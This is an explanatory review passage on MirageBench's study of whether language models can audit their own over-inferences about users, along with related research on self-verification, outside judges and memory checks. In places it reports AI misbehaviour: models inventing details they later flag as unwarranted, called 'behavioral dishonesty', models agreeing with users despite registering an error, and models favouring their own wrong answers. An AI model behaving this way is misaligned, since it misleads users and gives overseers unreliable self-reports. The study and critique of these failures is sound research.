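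Qwen3-8B ranks first on one list and last on the other, so its difference in rank (d) is 11 and its d² is 121. The d² values for all 12 models add up to 458, which gives a rank correlation of −0.60.

If the two orders were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would still turn up about 4.4% of the time (p = 0.044). Sun and colleagues also ran a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 12 models at random from the list, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the correlation each time. The middle 95% of the results ran from −0.90 to +0.06. Because two DeepSeek models are hardly independent evidence, the researchers also tried drawing whole families of models, and the range was −0.87 to +0.14. They call the finding exploratory because both ranges include zero.

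Bootstrapping can't make up for having too few models. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) explains that, in its comparisons of fewer than 30 models, resampling only shows how much a correlation depends on which models the researchers happened to test.

The correlation depends a good deal on which models are included. Sun and colleagues don't report it with particular models left out, but it is simple to recalculate from their published rates. Without Qwen3-8B, the correlation weakens to about −0.48, and without GPT-4o mini as well, to about −0.33. Neither figure would be significant at the usual 5% level with so few models. Leaving out only Kimi K2.5 strengthens the correlation to about −0.70. A rank correlation limits the influence of one extreme case, but *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed* shows that this protection weakens when there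 are two or more.

In the same table, the inversion comes from four models (Qwen3-8B, GPT-4o mini and the two DeepSeek models) that have the lowest self-reported rates and the highest judged rates. A developer who compared any two of the 12 models and picked the one that reported less over-inference would pick the worse model, by the judge's labels, in 47 of the 66 possible pairs. The choice would be wrong in 36 of the 38 pairs that include at least one of those four models, but in only 11 of the 28 pairs among the other eight. Across those eight models, the correlation is about +0.29.

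Choosing four models after seeing the results makes the contrast look cleaner than it would in a fresh sample. The pattern still supports a conclusion narrower than a general inversion: a very low self-reported rate is a warning sign, but a moderate or high one is of little use for comparing models.

### Equal rates, different claims

Sun and colleagues classify Gemini 3 Flash, whose two rates match exactly, as calibrated. But the model and the judge may have flagged different claims. If an answer makes ten claims, the model could flag four and the judge a different four. Both rates would be 40%, but the audit would have missed every invention and rejected four sound claims. Gemini 3 Flash presumably does better than that, but the paper can't show how much better, because the model and the judge each draw up their own list of claims.

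A model and the judge can list very different numbers of claims for the same answer. GPT-5.5 lists an average of about 34 claims per answer, while the judge lists 12. GPT-5.5 therefore flags about 16 claims per answer as unsupported and the judge fewer than five, even though the shares they flag differ by only eight percentage points. Qwen3-8B lists about ten claims per answer and flags between one and two, while the judge lists 14 and flags nearly seven. Even if each of Qwen3-8B's flags matched a different claim flagged by the judge, its audit would catch only about a fifth of the unsupported claims.

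Sun and colleagues argue that the rates are still comparable, because a percentage is stable when different extractors produce lists of different lengths. That is true only if the longer list splits supported and unsupported material equally finely. Suppose a model writes that Alex Chen enjoys climbing and has a cosy, minimalist flat full of plants. A judge might count two claims, the climbing and the flat, and label the flat unsupported, for a rate of 50%. An auditor that listed "cosy", "minimalist" and "full of plants" separately would label three out of four claims unsupported, or 75%, although the two agree about every detail. Some of GPT-5.5's apparent strictness could come from this difference in counting.

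A cleaner design would give the model the judge's list of claims without the labels and ask it to label each one. Researchers could then count how many inventions the model caught and how many sound claims it rejected.

### Ranking one model's answers

Within a single model, Sun and colleagues compare whole answers, which they split into a better and a worse half at the median judged rate. They measure the audit with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which medical researchers use to evaluate diagnostic tests. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* defines it as the probability that a random person with a disease has a higher test value than a random healthy person. In MirageBench, it is the probability that a random answer from the worse half has a higher self-reported rate than one from the better half. Guessing scores 0.5 and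 a perfect audit scores 1.

The scores run from 0.58 for Qwen3-8B to 0.83 for Qwen3.6 Plus. GPT-5.4 nano (0.61) and GPT-4o mini (0.65) also score low, and the other eight models lie between 0.74 and 0.81. The paper's text puts nine models above 0.75, but its table has seven above 0.75 and one exactly at it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 0.74 covers only 617 of its 900 answers, because the others lacked a valid audit or a valid judgement. That score could be misleading if the model's audits tended to fail on the longest answers or those with the most inventions.

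The abstract states that a self-audit ranks a model's "own claims moderately well", but these scores can't show that. An audit could correctly give a bad recommendation letter a high rate while flagging the wrong sentences in it. That might be enough to decide which letters to check, but not which entries to delete from a memory system.

A more serious problem is that each score pools six tasks. Home descriptions have about twice the over-inference rate of gift recommendations, so an audit that flagged claims about homes more often than claims about gifts would score above 0.5 even if it couldn't tell a good home description from a bad one.

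Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, sets out the mathematics of a similar problem, in which researchers try to predict whether a model will solve a maths question. With tasks in place of questions, the formula is:

pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between tasks)

Here λ is the share of comparisons in which both answers come from the same task. With six tasks of equal size and an even split between better and worse answers, λ is at most one sixth. At least five of every six comparisons are therefore between answers from different tasks, such as a home description and a gift recommendation.

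To see how much this could matter, suppose the worse half contains 80% of the home descriptions and letters, 50% of the itineraries and answers about stress, and 20% of the dating profiles and gift recommendations. The paper doesn't report the real shares, but these are plausible given the average rates. A score based only on which of these three pairs of tasks an answer belonged to would have an AUROC of 0.77. Only five of the 12 models beat that. The models' audits may well contain information about individual answers, but the pooled scores can't establish that.

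In other research, such scores have sometimes fallen sharply when the comparison was limited to answers to the same question. Bulut trained a probe to predict, from a model's internal activations during the first four tokens of its reasoning, whether it would solve a maths problem. The probe's AUROC was 0.849 across problems. It fell to 0.496, no better than chance, when comparing attempts at the same problem, using the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to do so. The probe had apparently learned to recognise hard problems. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports a milder drop for one measure of a model's certainty, from 0.799 overall to 0.583 between answers to the same question.

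We can't predict from these studies how large any drop would be in MirageBench, because it has six tasks and scores something different. But *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that pooling can reverse the order of two methods, so it would be rash to conclude that Qwen3.6 Plus audits itself better than GLM-5.1 does. Sun and colleagues don't report a separate AUROC for each model's 150 home descriptions, its 150 letters and so on, but they could settle the question by calculating these from data they already have.

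### Strict and lenient models

Sun and colleagues explain the inversion by how strictly models label their own claims. They describe Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.5 as strict because these models readily label their inferences as problematic. GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-8B are lenient and label nearly everything as reasonable, so their self-reported rates can be low however much they invent.

A model's strictness is separate from its ability to tell good claims from bad ones, just as a teacher who marks every essay 20 points too low can still rank the essays correctly. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) calls the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones *sensitivity* and distinguishes it from *calibration*. GPT-5.4 nano has the third-highest self-reported rate, 49.0%, but its AUROC is only 0.61, so it flags many claims without reliably picking out the answers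 that deserve it. Kimi K2.5 is stricter still and has an AUROC of 0.81. A high self-reported rate is therefore not evidence that a model is good at identifying its own faults.

Other research makes the difference in strictness plausible. Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026), in *Agents-as-Peers*, had 12 models grade each other's answers to 420 questions, and some graded much more generously than others despite using the same rubric. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) cites evidence that models' scoring habits are stable over time and distinctive enough to identify the model.

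Differences in strictness alone would make self-reported rates useless for comparing models, but they wouldn't make the correlation negative. Sun and colleagues suggest that the correlation is negative because models that recognise their unsupported claims also write more cautiously, but the evidence for this is thin. Kimi K2.5 is the strictest model, yet its judged rate is above average. Claude Opus 4.6 has a low judged rate, but its self-reported rate of 41.6% is close to the mean. Among the eight models with the highest self-reported rates, the stricter ones don't make fewer unsupported claims.

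Margalit and colleagues found something similar, in that models whose answers received better grades tended to grade more harshly (a correlation of −0.685 between generosity and grades received). They treat this as a description of their 12 models, not as a general rule. Self-assessment also doesn't always rank models backwards. In the same study, the grades models gave themselves on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, correlated positively with their accuracy (0.538), although grades from other models correlated with it much more strongly (0.904).

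A simpler explanation for MirageBench's result is that some models are worse at both avoiding inventions and finding them. A model that can't distinguish an invention from an inference will probably write more inventions and miss them afterwards. Qwen3-8B, a small model, and GPT-4o mini, the oldest in the test, fit this explanation. GPT-5.4 nano doesn't, because its audits are poor but it has the third-lowest judged rate. Researchers could test whether strict labelling makes a model more cautious by training one to label its claims more strictly and checking whether its answers change.

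### Whether models know that they are inventing

When models listed what they could reasonably infer from the three facts, the judge found at most 4.6% of the claims incorrect, on average 38.6 percentage points below the over-inference rate. Sun and colleagues infer that models can identify certain claims as unwarranted when asked, but make them freely when nobody is monitoring them. They call this a form of "behavioral dishonesty".

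The comparison appears to mix two measures. The over-inference rate counts unsupported claims, but "incorrect" is one of the marks the judge uses in its separate check against the hidden profile. If the listing figure counts those marks, the claim that Alex loves science fiction would be unsupported in a dating profile but not incorrect in a list, because Alex does read it. A claim about warm lighting in Alex's flat wouldn't be incorrect either, unless the hidden profile described the lighting.

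In principle, then, 40% of the claims in a list could be unsupported and only 3% incorrect. The real lists are probably much better than that, since the prompt asks for reasonable inferences and a reason for each. But the 38.6 points don't measure the improvement, so the listing test is less convincing than it first appears as evidence that models can keep to the facts when told to. Takano's résumé experiment is a better guide, because it counted unsupported claims the same way with and without the strict rules. To make their comparison fair, Sun and colleagues would need to publish either the four labels for the listed claims or the share of incorrect claims in the ordinary answers.

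Even if only 3% of the listed claims were unsupported, this wouldn't show that models recognise their inventions, because a model can list a few safe inferences about Alex without considering the warm lighting. In the self-audit, which does make the model consider the lighting, Qwen3-8B flags about one in eight of the claims it lists, while Kimi K2.5 flags more than half. A correct label in the audit also doesn't prove that the model had recognised the problem when it was writing the answer.

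Sun and colleagues support their reading by citing *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026), which studied the inner workings of 12 open models. It found a small set of attention heads (components that move information between parts of a text) that register when a statement is wrong, both when the model assesses the statement by itself and when a user is pressing the model to agree with it. Switching off these heads in one small model raised its rate of false agreement from 28% to 81% but hardly changed its accuracy on facts.

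This is good evidence that a model can register an error and agree anyway, but it concerns statements the model has grounds to consider false. A model has no evidence about whether Alex's flat has plants. Pandey also found that the same heads produce a different signal on matters of opinion, where there is no fact to get wrong, so the result may not carry over to guesses about a user.

Sun and colleagues also cite Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) as evidence that models reliably detect their internal states, even if they can't reliably identify them. Lindsey planted concepts in models' activations and asked whether they noticed. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the concept and named it correctly about 20% of the time. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) adds that the models almost never reported a planted concept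 when there was none. A self-audit with similar error rates would raise few false alarms but leave most inventions in place. However, a self-audit shouldn't need introspection, since the model only has to compare a text with three sentences.

### Choosing a model and sorting its answers

A developer comparing self-reported rates would choose Qwen3-8B (13.0%) over GLM-5.1 (49.6%), but by the judge's labels Qwen3-8B is worse, at 48.7% to 40.2%. Choosing the model with the highest self-reported rate wouldn't work well either, because that is Kimi K2.5, and six of the other 11 models have lower judged rates.

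Using the same cut-off for every model would also cause problems. If it blocked any answer with a self-reported rate above 30%, it would probably pass most of Qwen3-8B's answers and block most of Kimi K2.5's, although the two models' judged rates are less than six points apart.

Sorting a single model's answers is a more defensible use. A developer could have the model audit a batch of its answers, then send those with the highest rates to a person or another model for checking. Sun and colleagues recommend a separate cut-off for each model. But their scores apply to a mixture of tasks, so a company whose assistant writes only recommendation letters has no published figure for that task. It could get one by having an outside judge label a few hundred of its letters, then checking whether the model's own rates put them in roughly the same order.

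## What studies of self-checking on other tasks add

MirageBench can't show which inventions a self-audit catches, because the model and the judge list claims separately. Studies of question answering can show which errors a model catches, because the researchers have an answer key. Most of these studies find that models accept too many of their own wrong answers. That fits Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini, whose audits reported far less over-inference than the judge found, but not the seven models whose audits reported more than the judge found.

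### Accepting their own wrong answers

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models that can read images. The models answered questions such as where a structure lies or whether a disease is present, drawn from five medical datasets. Each model then saw the image, the question and its own answer in a new conversation and judged whether the answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers.

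A model might accept its own wrong answers because it accepts almost any answer. To test this, the researchers collected 20,394 wrong answers from the six models and had every model judge all of them, without telling it which model had written each one. Their analysis adjusted for how lenient each model was and how convincing its mistakes were, and expressed the remaining effect of a model judging its own mistake as an odds ratio.

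Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a model accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers, its odds of accepting one are 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 2.32, the lowest of the six, would raise those odds to about 3.5, so the model would accept 78% of its own wrong answers. The highest ratio, 8.53, would raise the odds to about 12.8, or 93% of its own wrong answers. A ratio of 8.53 therefore doesn't mean that a model accepts its own wrong answers 8.53 times as often as other models' wrong answers.

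| Model | Odds ratio, own wrong answers | Extra acceptance of own wrong answers (points) | Extra acceptance of own correct answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 18.1 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 18.7 | 4.8 |

The last two columns come from a smaller follow-up with 1,200 answers, half of them correct. The models also favoured their own correct answers, but the preference was on average 7.1 percentage points stronger for wrong ones. Jin and colleagues conclude that the models' general preference for their own output can't fully explain the result. This conclusion is less secure than the main finding, because the average difference falls to about 3.3 points without Gemma-4-E4B, and no single model's difference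 was significant once the researchers corrected for testing six models.

The preference may also come from repeating an error rather than from favouritism. When the models answered the same questions again without seeing their first answers, they corrected only 8.3% of their mistakes. In about 76% of cases they repeated the mistake or gave an answer compatible with it, apparently because they had misread the image the same way both times. Similarly, the association that led a model to invent a minimalist flat could still affect its judgement when it audits the profile, regardless of whom the profile is attributed to.

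Where the answer appears in the conversation also affects how models judge it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models often judge an action more leniently when it is in their own earlier turn than when a user presents it in a new conversation. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a similar blind spot, in which models miss errors in their own output but correct the same errors when they come from an external source. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), the blind-spot rate averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that lacked special training in reasoning. Auditing in a new conversation is therefore an easy precaution, but when Jin and colleagues did this, their models still accepted most of their own mistakes.

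The bias does not appear in every task. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested four models on revising drafts to meet instructions that a program could check, and found little or no self-preference. The paper notes that earlier work found self-preference most clearly when models scored or compared the quality of free-form text. A profile audit falls between these two kinds of task, because a program could almost check whether a fact mentions a cat, but deciding whether one night of watching anime makes someone a night owl takes judgement.

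Stronger models also find more errors. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians label 1,860 steps in solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for olympiad-level problems, and asked 29 models to label the same steps. The published scores imply that GPT-4.1 caught about 14% of the wrong steps, Claude Sonnet 4 about 44% and GPT-5 at least 78%. Each model judged solutions from all three sources, so these figures don't measure self-checking alone. But they are a good reason not to assume that today's best models would accept 71% of their own mistakes, as the small models Jin and colleagues tested did.

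### Signals inside the model

A model that accepts a wrong answer might still contain an internal signal of the error. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, looked for such a signal in Gemma 3 27B. The model answered 7,227 trivia questions from TriviaQA and gave its confidence in each answer. It then saw each question with its answer and judged whether the answer was correct.

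Gemma got 75.5% of the questions right. When it checked its answers, it accepted 98% of the correct ones and 68% of the wrong ones, so it caught about a third of its mistakes. By these figures, more than four in five of the answers it rejected were wrong, so its rejections were worth acting on. Its approval added little, because about 18% of the answers it accepted were still wrong, compared with 24.5% of all its answers.

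The researchers next tried to predict which wrong answers Gemma would reject, scoring the predictions by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The probabilities Gemma had given to the words of its answer did no better than chance (0.48). Its stated confidence did better (0.74), and a probe that read Gemma's activations just after the answer did best (0.96). At that point the model hadn't yet reached the instruction to check the answer, so it must assess an answer to some extent simply by reading it.

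These activations also affect the verdict. When the researchers scrambled the answer inside the model, Gemma could no longer tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the activations at this position alone recovered about 74% of that ability.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model has more information about its accuracy than it reports. The 0.96 is weaker support for this than it looks, because it measures how well the probe predicts Gemma's verdict, not whether the answer is wrong. When Gemma accepted a wrong answer, the probe usually predicted that it would. A developer who used the probe instead of Gemma's verdict would therefore miss many of the same mistakes.

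Better evidence comes from the 856 wrong answers that Gemma went on to change. Its stated confidence barely predicted which of the new answers would be correct (0.52), while a probe did slightly better (0.61). Gemma therefore seems to contain a little information about correctness that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

Gemma was better at rejecting wrong answers that the researchers supplied, even plausible ones, than at rejecting its own. This could be a bias towards its own work, but a simpler explanation is that a model's own wrong answer is the one it rated highest of all those it could have written, so it had already rated the supplied answer lower.

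The main findings held for a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and for a second task, MNLI. In MNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This is closer to a profile audit than trivia is, because both sentences are in the prompt. The researchers used only the "neither" cases. An invented flat in a user profile would also be a "neither" case, because the revealed facts don't imply it or rule it out.

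A model may check itself better if it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, had three models paraphrase true sentences and change one detail to make each false, for example by turning a Scottish musician into an Irish one. The models later judged whether each sentence contained misinformation, either immediately or after reasoning step by step.

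| Model | False sentences caught, immediate answer (%) | False sentences caught, with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21.9 | 58.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23.3 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.4 | 68.5 |

Between 84% and 89% of the sentences that the models flagged were false, with or without reasoning. The models are old by now, and the sentences described as "their own hallucinations" were ones they had falsified on request. A model that writes "Ireland" because a prompt asked for an error may well be able to identify the musician as Scottish, which should make the error easier to catch than an unprompted one.

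Detection also depended on the topic. With reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo caught more than 80% of the false sentences about geography and companies, but fewer than 40% of those about people and entertainment. It did better on subjects whose Wikipedia pages get more views, presumably because its training data covered them more fully. A private user has no Wikipedia page, so a model checking their profile has to rely on the facts in the prompt.

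### Access to its own earlier states

A model might also catch an invention by detecting how it came to write it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a similar experiment, in which Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. By default, the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also planted the concept of bread in the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. The visible text was the same both times, so the model's answer must have depended partly on its earlier internal state.

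This access is real but partial. Lindsey calls such abilities highly unreliable and warns that models may make up the further details they give about their thoughts. Training seems to matter a good deal. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites work by Rivera and Africa in which light additional training taught models to detect up to 95.5% of planted concepts without false alarms.

Even a perfect version of this ability might not help with user profiles. When a model writes that a user's flat is full of plants, the detail comes from the model's own associations. Checking its earlier state could confirm that it meant to mention plants, but not that the user had mentioned them. An audit in a new conversation would lack access even to that state, because the model would be reading the profile as ordinary text.

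### An argument that no check works without labels

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, makes a broader argument against self-checking. Wang proves that a model's own signals alone cannot guarantee an accurate estimate of its *calibration error*, the gap between how confident it is and how often it is right. Such a guarantee requires *labels*, meaning independent knowledge of which answers are correct.

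The proof compares two cases. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gives 80% confidence every time:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| What an auditor without labels sees | 100 answers, each at 80% confidence | 100 answers, each at 80% confidence |
| Answers that are correct | 80 | 30 |
| Calibration error | 0 points | 50 points |

An auditor without labels has the same information in both cases, so any method must give the same estimate for both. An estimate of 0 is correct in case A but off by 50 points in case B, and the reverse is true for an estimate of 50. The safest estimate is 25, which is off by 25 points in either case. Asking the model to check itself ten more times doesn't help if it would respond the same way in both cases, and reading its activations doesn't help if those would also be the same.

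In general, the worst-case error is at least half the difference between the two cases. Wang puts this bound at one half (50 points), which requires calibration errors of 0 and 100 points. An error of 100 points is possible only at the extremes, for instance when a model is fully confident and always wrong. At 80% confidence, the largest possible error is 80 points, so the bound would be 40 points.

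Wang then applies the theorem to hallucination and concludes that self-reported hallucination rates have "zero information-theoretic content". This is partly right. The model in the example might report that 20% of its answers are wrong, which is accurate in case A but far too low in case B, where 70% are wrong. A company that publishes such a figure without checking any answers has not shown which case applies.

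But the theorem concerns the worst case. It proves that self-reports can mislead, but in Wang's own data they often track the truth. On MMLU, a set of about 14,000 exam questions, the confidence of three models correlated with their accuracy at between 0.55 and 0.95. Confidence didn't reliably predict the size of the calibration gap, though the correlations were still between 0.39 and 0.53. Two of those three weren't statistically significant, but correlations of that size are hardly evidence that confidence carries no information.

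Gemma's rejections of its trivia answers were informative too, though we know this only because TriviaQA comes with an answer key. A fairly small number of labels can be enough, since checking 20 randomly chosen answers would almost always distinguish a model that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 30% of the time. After that, the model's reports may help us decide which other answers to check.

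Wang points out that the same theorem applies to an outside model that has no labels. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer an outside judge to a self-audit. The case for an outside judge needs other support, such as a comparison of its verdicts with a person's.

The judge's capability can matter, contrary to Wang's further claim that it makes no difference. The proof requires two cases that look identical to the judge but have different correct answers. Such cases exist for a trivia question when the judge doesn't know the answer, but not for the claim that 17 × 23 = 391, because the answer follows from the question and a competent judge can work it out.

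### How far this applies to user profiles

The theorem applies in full to a profile audit if the audit is meant to establish whether the claims are *true*. Two software engineers in Seattle could both have gone climbing last weekend and had a cat knock over their coffee, while only one of them keeps plants. A profile that mentions plants would be right about one and wrong about the other, and no auditor could tell which from the three facts they share.

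MirageBench's audit instead tests whether the claims are *supported*. This depends only on the claim, the three facts and the definitions of the four labels, all of which are in the prompt. Two cases with identical text can't differ in whether a revealed fact mentions plants. Borderline labels aside, Wang's argument doesn't rule out a model auditing itself accurately.

Research on which tasks are easy to check is also mildly encouraging. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine tasks and measured how much a check would improve the answers that a system keeps:

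verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

By this formula, Gemma gains about six points by checking its trivia answers, since 81.6% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 75.5% of all its answers. Lu and colleagues found larger gains in maths and logic puzzles than in tasks that rely on knowledge. Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving it, while checking a fact takes mostly the same knowledge as stating it. Comparing a dating profile with three sentences seems more like checking a Sudoku.

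However, models gained least from checking their own answers, and more from having a model of a different family check them. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models have little to gain because they already check themselves as they work. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their answers. This explanation may not apply to profiles, because models that checked each claim against the facts as they wrote would presumably leave fewer claims unsupported. A separate audit of a profile could therefore have more errors left to find.

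Giving a model the evidence it needs doesn't guarantee that it will use it properly. In another experiment, Jin and colleagues asked five models to verify statements about where a marked region lay in an image, such as whether it was in the left or right half. The models returned a correct verdict in 48% of attempts, and in only 57% when the prompt included the exact coordinate that settled the question. These were small models and some of their outputs were unusable, but the task required little more than comparing a number with one half.

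An auditor can also have the right evidence but check for the wrong thing. *Faithful by Design* (2026) examined machine-written summaries of clinical trials, in which unsupported claims were the most common fault. An automated test checked whether each sentence was logically consistent with the trial record, but it did not help find these claims (its scores correlated at −0.06 with the human ratings). A sentence can be consistent with a record without coming from it. For example, a preference for warm lighting is consistent with a user's mentions of a climbing trip and a cat, so a model that checks only whether a claim fits the user will accept it.

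The wording of the question may partly explain why so many of MirageBench's audits were strict. Jin et al. and Kumaran et al. asked their models whether an answer was correct, which makes it easy to agree. MirageBench's prompt lists stereotypes and fabrications among the labels, which gives the model kinds of fault to look for. Splitting claims more finely could also have raised the self-reported rates.

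Jin and colleagues got better results by making the check narrower. In their method, the model answers the question again without seeing its first answer. If the two answers differ, it identifies what in the image would decide between them, looks for that without seeing either answer, and then decides which one the evidence supports. On average, this method accepted 39.5% of wrong answers, compared with 58.9% for the next best method. Its verdicts were still only 61% accurate on average across correct and wrong answers, where guessing would give 50%.

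A profile audit could use the same idea by asking the model which of the three facts mentions the user's home, instead of whether a claim about the home is reasonable. MirageBench's audit already requires a reason for each label, but a model can give a reason such as "software engineers often like modern design" without pointing to anything the user said. None of these studies tried the narrower question on user profiles, though the experiment would take few resources.

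## Checking against the user's own words: outside judges and source records

Asking a model which of the user's sentences supports a claim works only if the model then compares the claim with that sentence correctly. All of MirageBench's over-inference rates depend on such a comparison, made by Claude Opus 4.7 as an outside judge. Some memory systems make a similar comparison before they save a claim. The judge's labels agree closely with a person's, but the checks inside memory systems have performed much worse in tests so far.

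### How closely the judge agrees with a person

To test the judge, Sun and colleagues drew 400 of the claims it had labelled, 100 for each of the four labels. One person relabelled them without seeing the judge's label, its reasoning or the name of the model that had made the claim. The person and the judge chose the same label for 89.8% of the claims, and they agreed on whether the claim was supported at all for 95.0%.

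Two labellers will sometimes agree by luck, especially when there are few labels to choose from. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Because the sample had equal numbers of each label, random labelling would match the judge 25% of the time with four labels and 50% with two. Kappa is (0.8975 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or 0.863, for the four labels, and (0.95 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 0.900, for supported against unsupported. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values above 0.8 count as almost perfect agreement.

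The disagreements are not evenly spread, however. Each row below covers 100 claims to which the judge gave the same label.

| Judge's label | Human: grounded | Human: reasonable | Human: stereotype | Human: fabricated | Unsupported, by the human's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasonable | 7 | 79 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Stereotype | 3 | 3 | 85 | 9 | 94 |
| Fabricated | 0 | 0 | 4 | 96 | 100 |

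The judge and the human disagreed in 20 cases about whether a claim was supported. The judge accepted a claim that the human rejected in 14 of them, and rejected a claim that the human accepted in the other six.

### The rate a person would have found

These counts make it possible to estimate what the over-inference rate would have been if the human had labelled everything. Multiplying each label's average share of claims in the full benchmark by the proportion that the human considered unsupported gives, in the order of the table:

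(25.9 × 0) + (32.5 × 0.14) + (10.5 × 0.94) + (31.1 × 1.00) = 45.5%

This 45.5% is calculated from the published tables; Sun and colleagues don't report it. It is about four points above their 41.6%. Most of the difference comes from only 14 claims, so sampling error alone could put the 45.5% anywhere from about 43% to 48%.

By the same weighting, the judge would catch about 90% of the claims this person considers unsupported, and about 1.5% of its flags would be false alarms. The judge is good but slightly lenient, so the headline rate is probably a little too low.

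If the judge makes the same kinds of mistake with every model, the correction hardly changes the models' order. Qwen3-8B would rise from 48.7% to 52.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 35.1% to 39.6%. The sample has only about 33 claims per model, too few to test that assumption.

The validation also used only one annotator, so it could not measure how often two people would disagree. Distinguishing a reasonable inference from a stereotype takes judgement, and a second person might have agreed with the judge on some of the 14 claims. The annotator checked only the labels, so the sample could not include any invention the judge had overlooked when listing the claims in a letter.

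Unlike the annotator, the judge could also see the user's hidden profile, which it needed for the separate accuracy check. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the profile may have influenced borderline labels. If the judge can see that Alex Chen reads science fiction, it might be more likely to call the guess reasonable, which would produce the kind of leniency found here. Rerunning the judge on the same 400 claims without the profile would be an easy way to test this.

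Finally, the judge may be biased towards Claude Opus 4.6, since Anthropic makes both. Claude Opus 4.6 has the second-lowest over-inference rate and the largest share of claims labelled reasonable (38.7%), the label on which the judge was most lenient. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, from a different developer, has almost as large a share (37.0%), so a simpler explanation is that both models draw more careful inferences than the others. The negative correlation between self-reported and judged rates also doesn't depend on Claude Opus 4.6, since it strengthens from −0.60 to −0.68 when that model is left out. Sun and colleagues leave a test with a second judge to future work.

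### The missing comparison

Sun and colleagues conclude that external verification is a more reliable basis for personalisation than a model's own report. They compared the judge with a person but compared the self-audits only with the judge, so when a model and the judge disagree about a claim, the study can't show which is right.

This matters even though the judge's kappa is high. Claude Opus 4.6 reported a rate of 41.6% for itself, and the judge gave it 35.4%. Applying the human correction to that model's labels gives about 40.2%, which is closer to the model's own figure than to the judge's. The self-reported figure is also closer to the corrected rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus and, narrowly, GPT-5.5. For Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini, the self-reported rates are far too low with or without the correction.

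Given the corrected figures, MirageBench hasn't shown that the judge is better than the stronger models' self-audits. The figures also don't establish that Claude Opus 4.6 audits itself better than the judge does, because they are rough for single models and a matching total doesn't show that an audit flagged the right claims.

A fair test would compare, claim by claim, the model's labels and the judge's labels with those of at least two people. The 400 claims already have one set of human labels, so a small version of this test would need little more than a second annotator and some extra queries to the 12 models.

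### Checking a claim before the system stores it

A judge that labels finished answers can measure fabrications but doesn't prevent them. A *write-time check* compares a claim with the user's words before the claim enters memory.

*Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) gives an example from HaluMem's simulated conversations. Sharon Brown hopes to establish a sports academy, and elsewhere the conversations describe her social network as supportive. The memory system went beyond the conversations on two points, storing that she is actively building the academy and that her network supports this effort.

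A check that combined features of several recent designs could deal with this entry in four steps.

1. It finds the user's words. The system looks up the passage about the academy and the one about Sharon's friends. *REMORA* (2026), a voice-based memory assistant, makes this easy by storing the exact words beside each summary, with a pointer to the transcript. Joshi (2026), in *Eywa*, describes a system that saves the original message before it derives any facts from it, and checks that details such as dates match exactly.
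2. It tests whether each part of the entry follows from those words. Sharon's interest in an academy does. The claim that she has started building it does not. The claim about her friends joins two true facts into a third that nobody stated.
3. It labels each part. Sun and colleagues recommend recording whether a claim was stated, inferred with a link to the evidence, or generated without evidence. Sharon's hope is stated, her friends' support for the academy is at best an inference, and the building work is unsupported.
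4. It decides what to do with each part. *TRACE* (2026), a schema for auditing the reasoning of AI agents, includes a memory gate with four outcomes: save the record, save it with a qualifier, quarantine it or reject it. Sharon's hope can go straight into memory, and the remark about her friends can go in as a guess. The system can reject the claim about building work, or hold it until she mentions signing a lease. If the answer matters for what she wants now, the assistant can ask her whether she has started.

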